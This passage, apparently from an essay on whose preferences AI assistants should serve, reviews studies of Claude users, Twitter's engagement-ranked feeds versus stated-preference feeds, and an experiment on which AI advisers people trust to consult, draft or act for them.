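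The study's findings about choices are harder to interpret. Many of these users asked for the verdict or the script, so Claude did what they had decided it should do. In Enoch's terms, they kept sovereignty because they had the last word, but perhaps lost non-alienation because they may not have been living by their own values. An assistant that only respected choices would write the message to the user's sister, while one that served the user's considered preferences might first ask her what she wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues saw only conversations, so they can't show how often anyone was actually harmed. They used an AI classifier to judge the potential for disempowerment, and they studied only Claude users. The ratings come from users who chose to leave them.

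### Feeds ranked by clicks and by stated preference

Social media companies have had this problem for longer. A feed that ranks posts by engagement learns from clicks, replies and shares, so it applies revealed preference on a large scale. Smitha Milli and her colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in 2023. For each participant, they compared posts chosen by the engagement algorithm with a chronological feed from the accounts that person followed. They then asked participants what they thought of the posts.

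Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. Participants said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked. Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a feed ranked posts by whether people said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

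These results concern only the preference target. They show that inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour produces a noticeably different feed from asking her what she prefers. Her answers may still not be her considered preferences, since she gave them quickly, in a survey, about posts that took seconds to read. A feed that respected her choice would let her pick the ranking rule and then keep to it, even if she picked one that favours angry posts. The results don't cover such a feed, because they only compare ranking by engagement with ranking by stated preference. A feed is also a limited model for an assistant, because it only decides what a person sees, whereas Dana's assistant can spend her money.

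Anthropic says it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. This shifts Claude's target from revealed preferences towards considered ones. But it gives users no more say than a content feed does unless Claude is also instructed to respect their autonomy.

### What people want from an adviser

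People might object to an assistant that decides for them, even if it knows their values well. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested part of this with 121 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant filled in a 21-item questionnaire about values, then saw eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers had started from 200 published dilemmas and kept those where the two options clearly set one value against another.

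The advisers differed in whether they matched the participant's decision, her reasons or both. For example, a participant might rank caring for others above achievement and have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The first adviser tells her to go to the party because being there shows that she cares. The second also tells her to go, but because it will strengthen her reputation. The third tells her to stay home, saying that caring for a friend over the years means not overextending herself. When participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own, they chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. The third adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

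Park and colleagues' study doesn't show that people like advisers who disagree with them for reasons they share, because it inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do. A person who scores slightly higher on care than on achievement may still intend to stay home and work, in which case the third adviser agreed with her actual decision. Park and colleagues also note that one value can lead to different actions, and that they didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered. The study therefore doesn't show that an assistant would be giving Dana what she wants from advice if it gave her the strongest case against her trip in terms of things she cares about.

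In the second part, participants imagined new tasks, including answering a hostile comment, giving money to charity and screening job candidates. For each task, they could pick an adviser to consult, pick one to act for them, or refuse all three. They could also let an adviser draft a reply to a friend. Among those who picked someone, choices moved by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser who shared only their reasons towards the one who also shared their decision. This erased the first adviser's earlier lead, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants no longer saw how the advisers would handle each task, so the extra control may not be the only cause of the change.

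Participants refused more often when the adviser would have more control. They turned down every adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the clearest because the tasks were identical. For acting, 28 of the 121 participants refused in all six tasks. The refusal rate for acting was similar whether the task was personal (37%) or affected other people (40%).

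This bears on the choice target because people often preferred to act for themselves even when an adviser shared both their measured values and the decision they favoured. So matching someone's preferences did not give an adviser her permission to act. People accepted an adviser acting for them in 62% of choices, though, so an assistant that always refused to take over would disappoint many users. The choices were hypothetical, with no real money or friendships at stake, and no adviser went against an instruction. The study therefore can't show how people would react to being overridden, or whether they would forgive it if the result was good.

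Park and colleagues also compared participants by how strongly they favoured one value over its rival. Refusals made up 16% of drafting choices among the third with the mildest priorities and 41% among the third with the strongest. The pattern was weaker for consulting and not statistically reliable for acting, and the analysis was exploratory. If the pattern holds up, the people whose values a model could infer most confidently are also the least willing to let it write for them.
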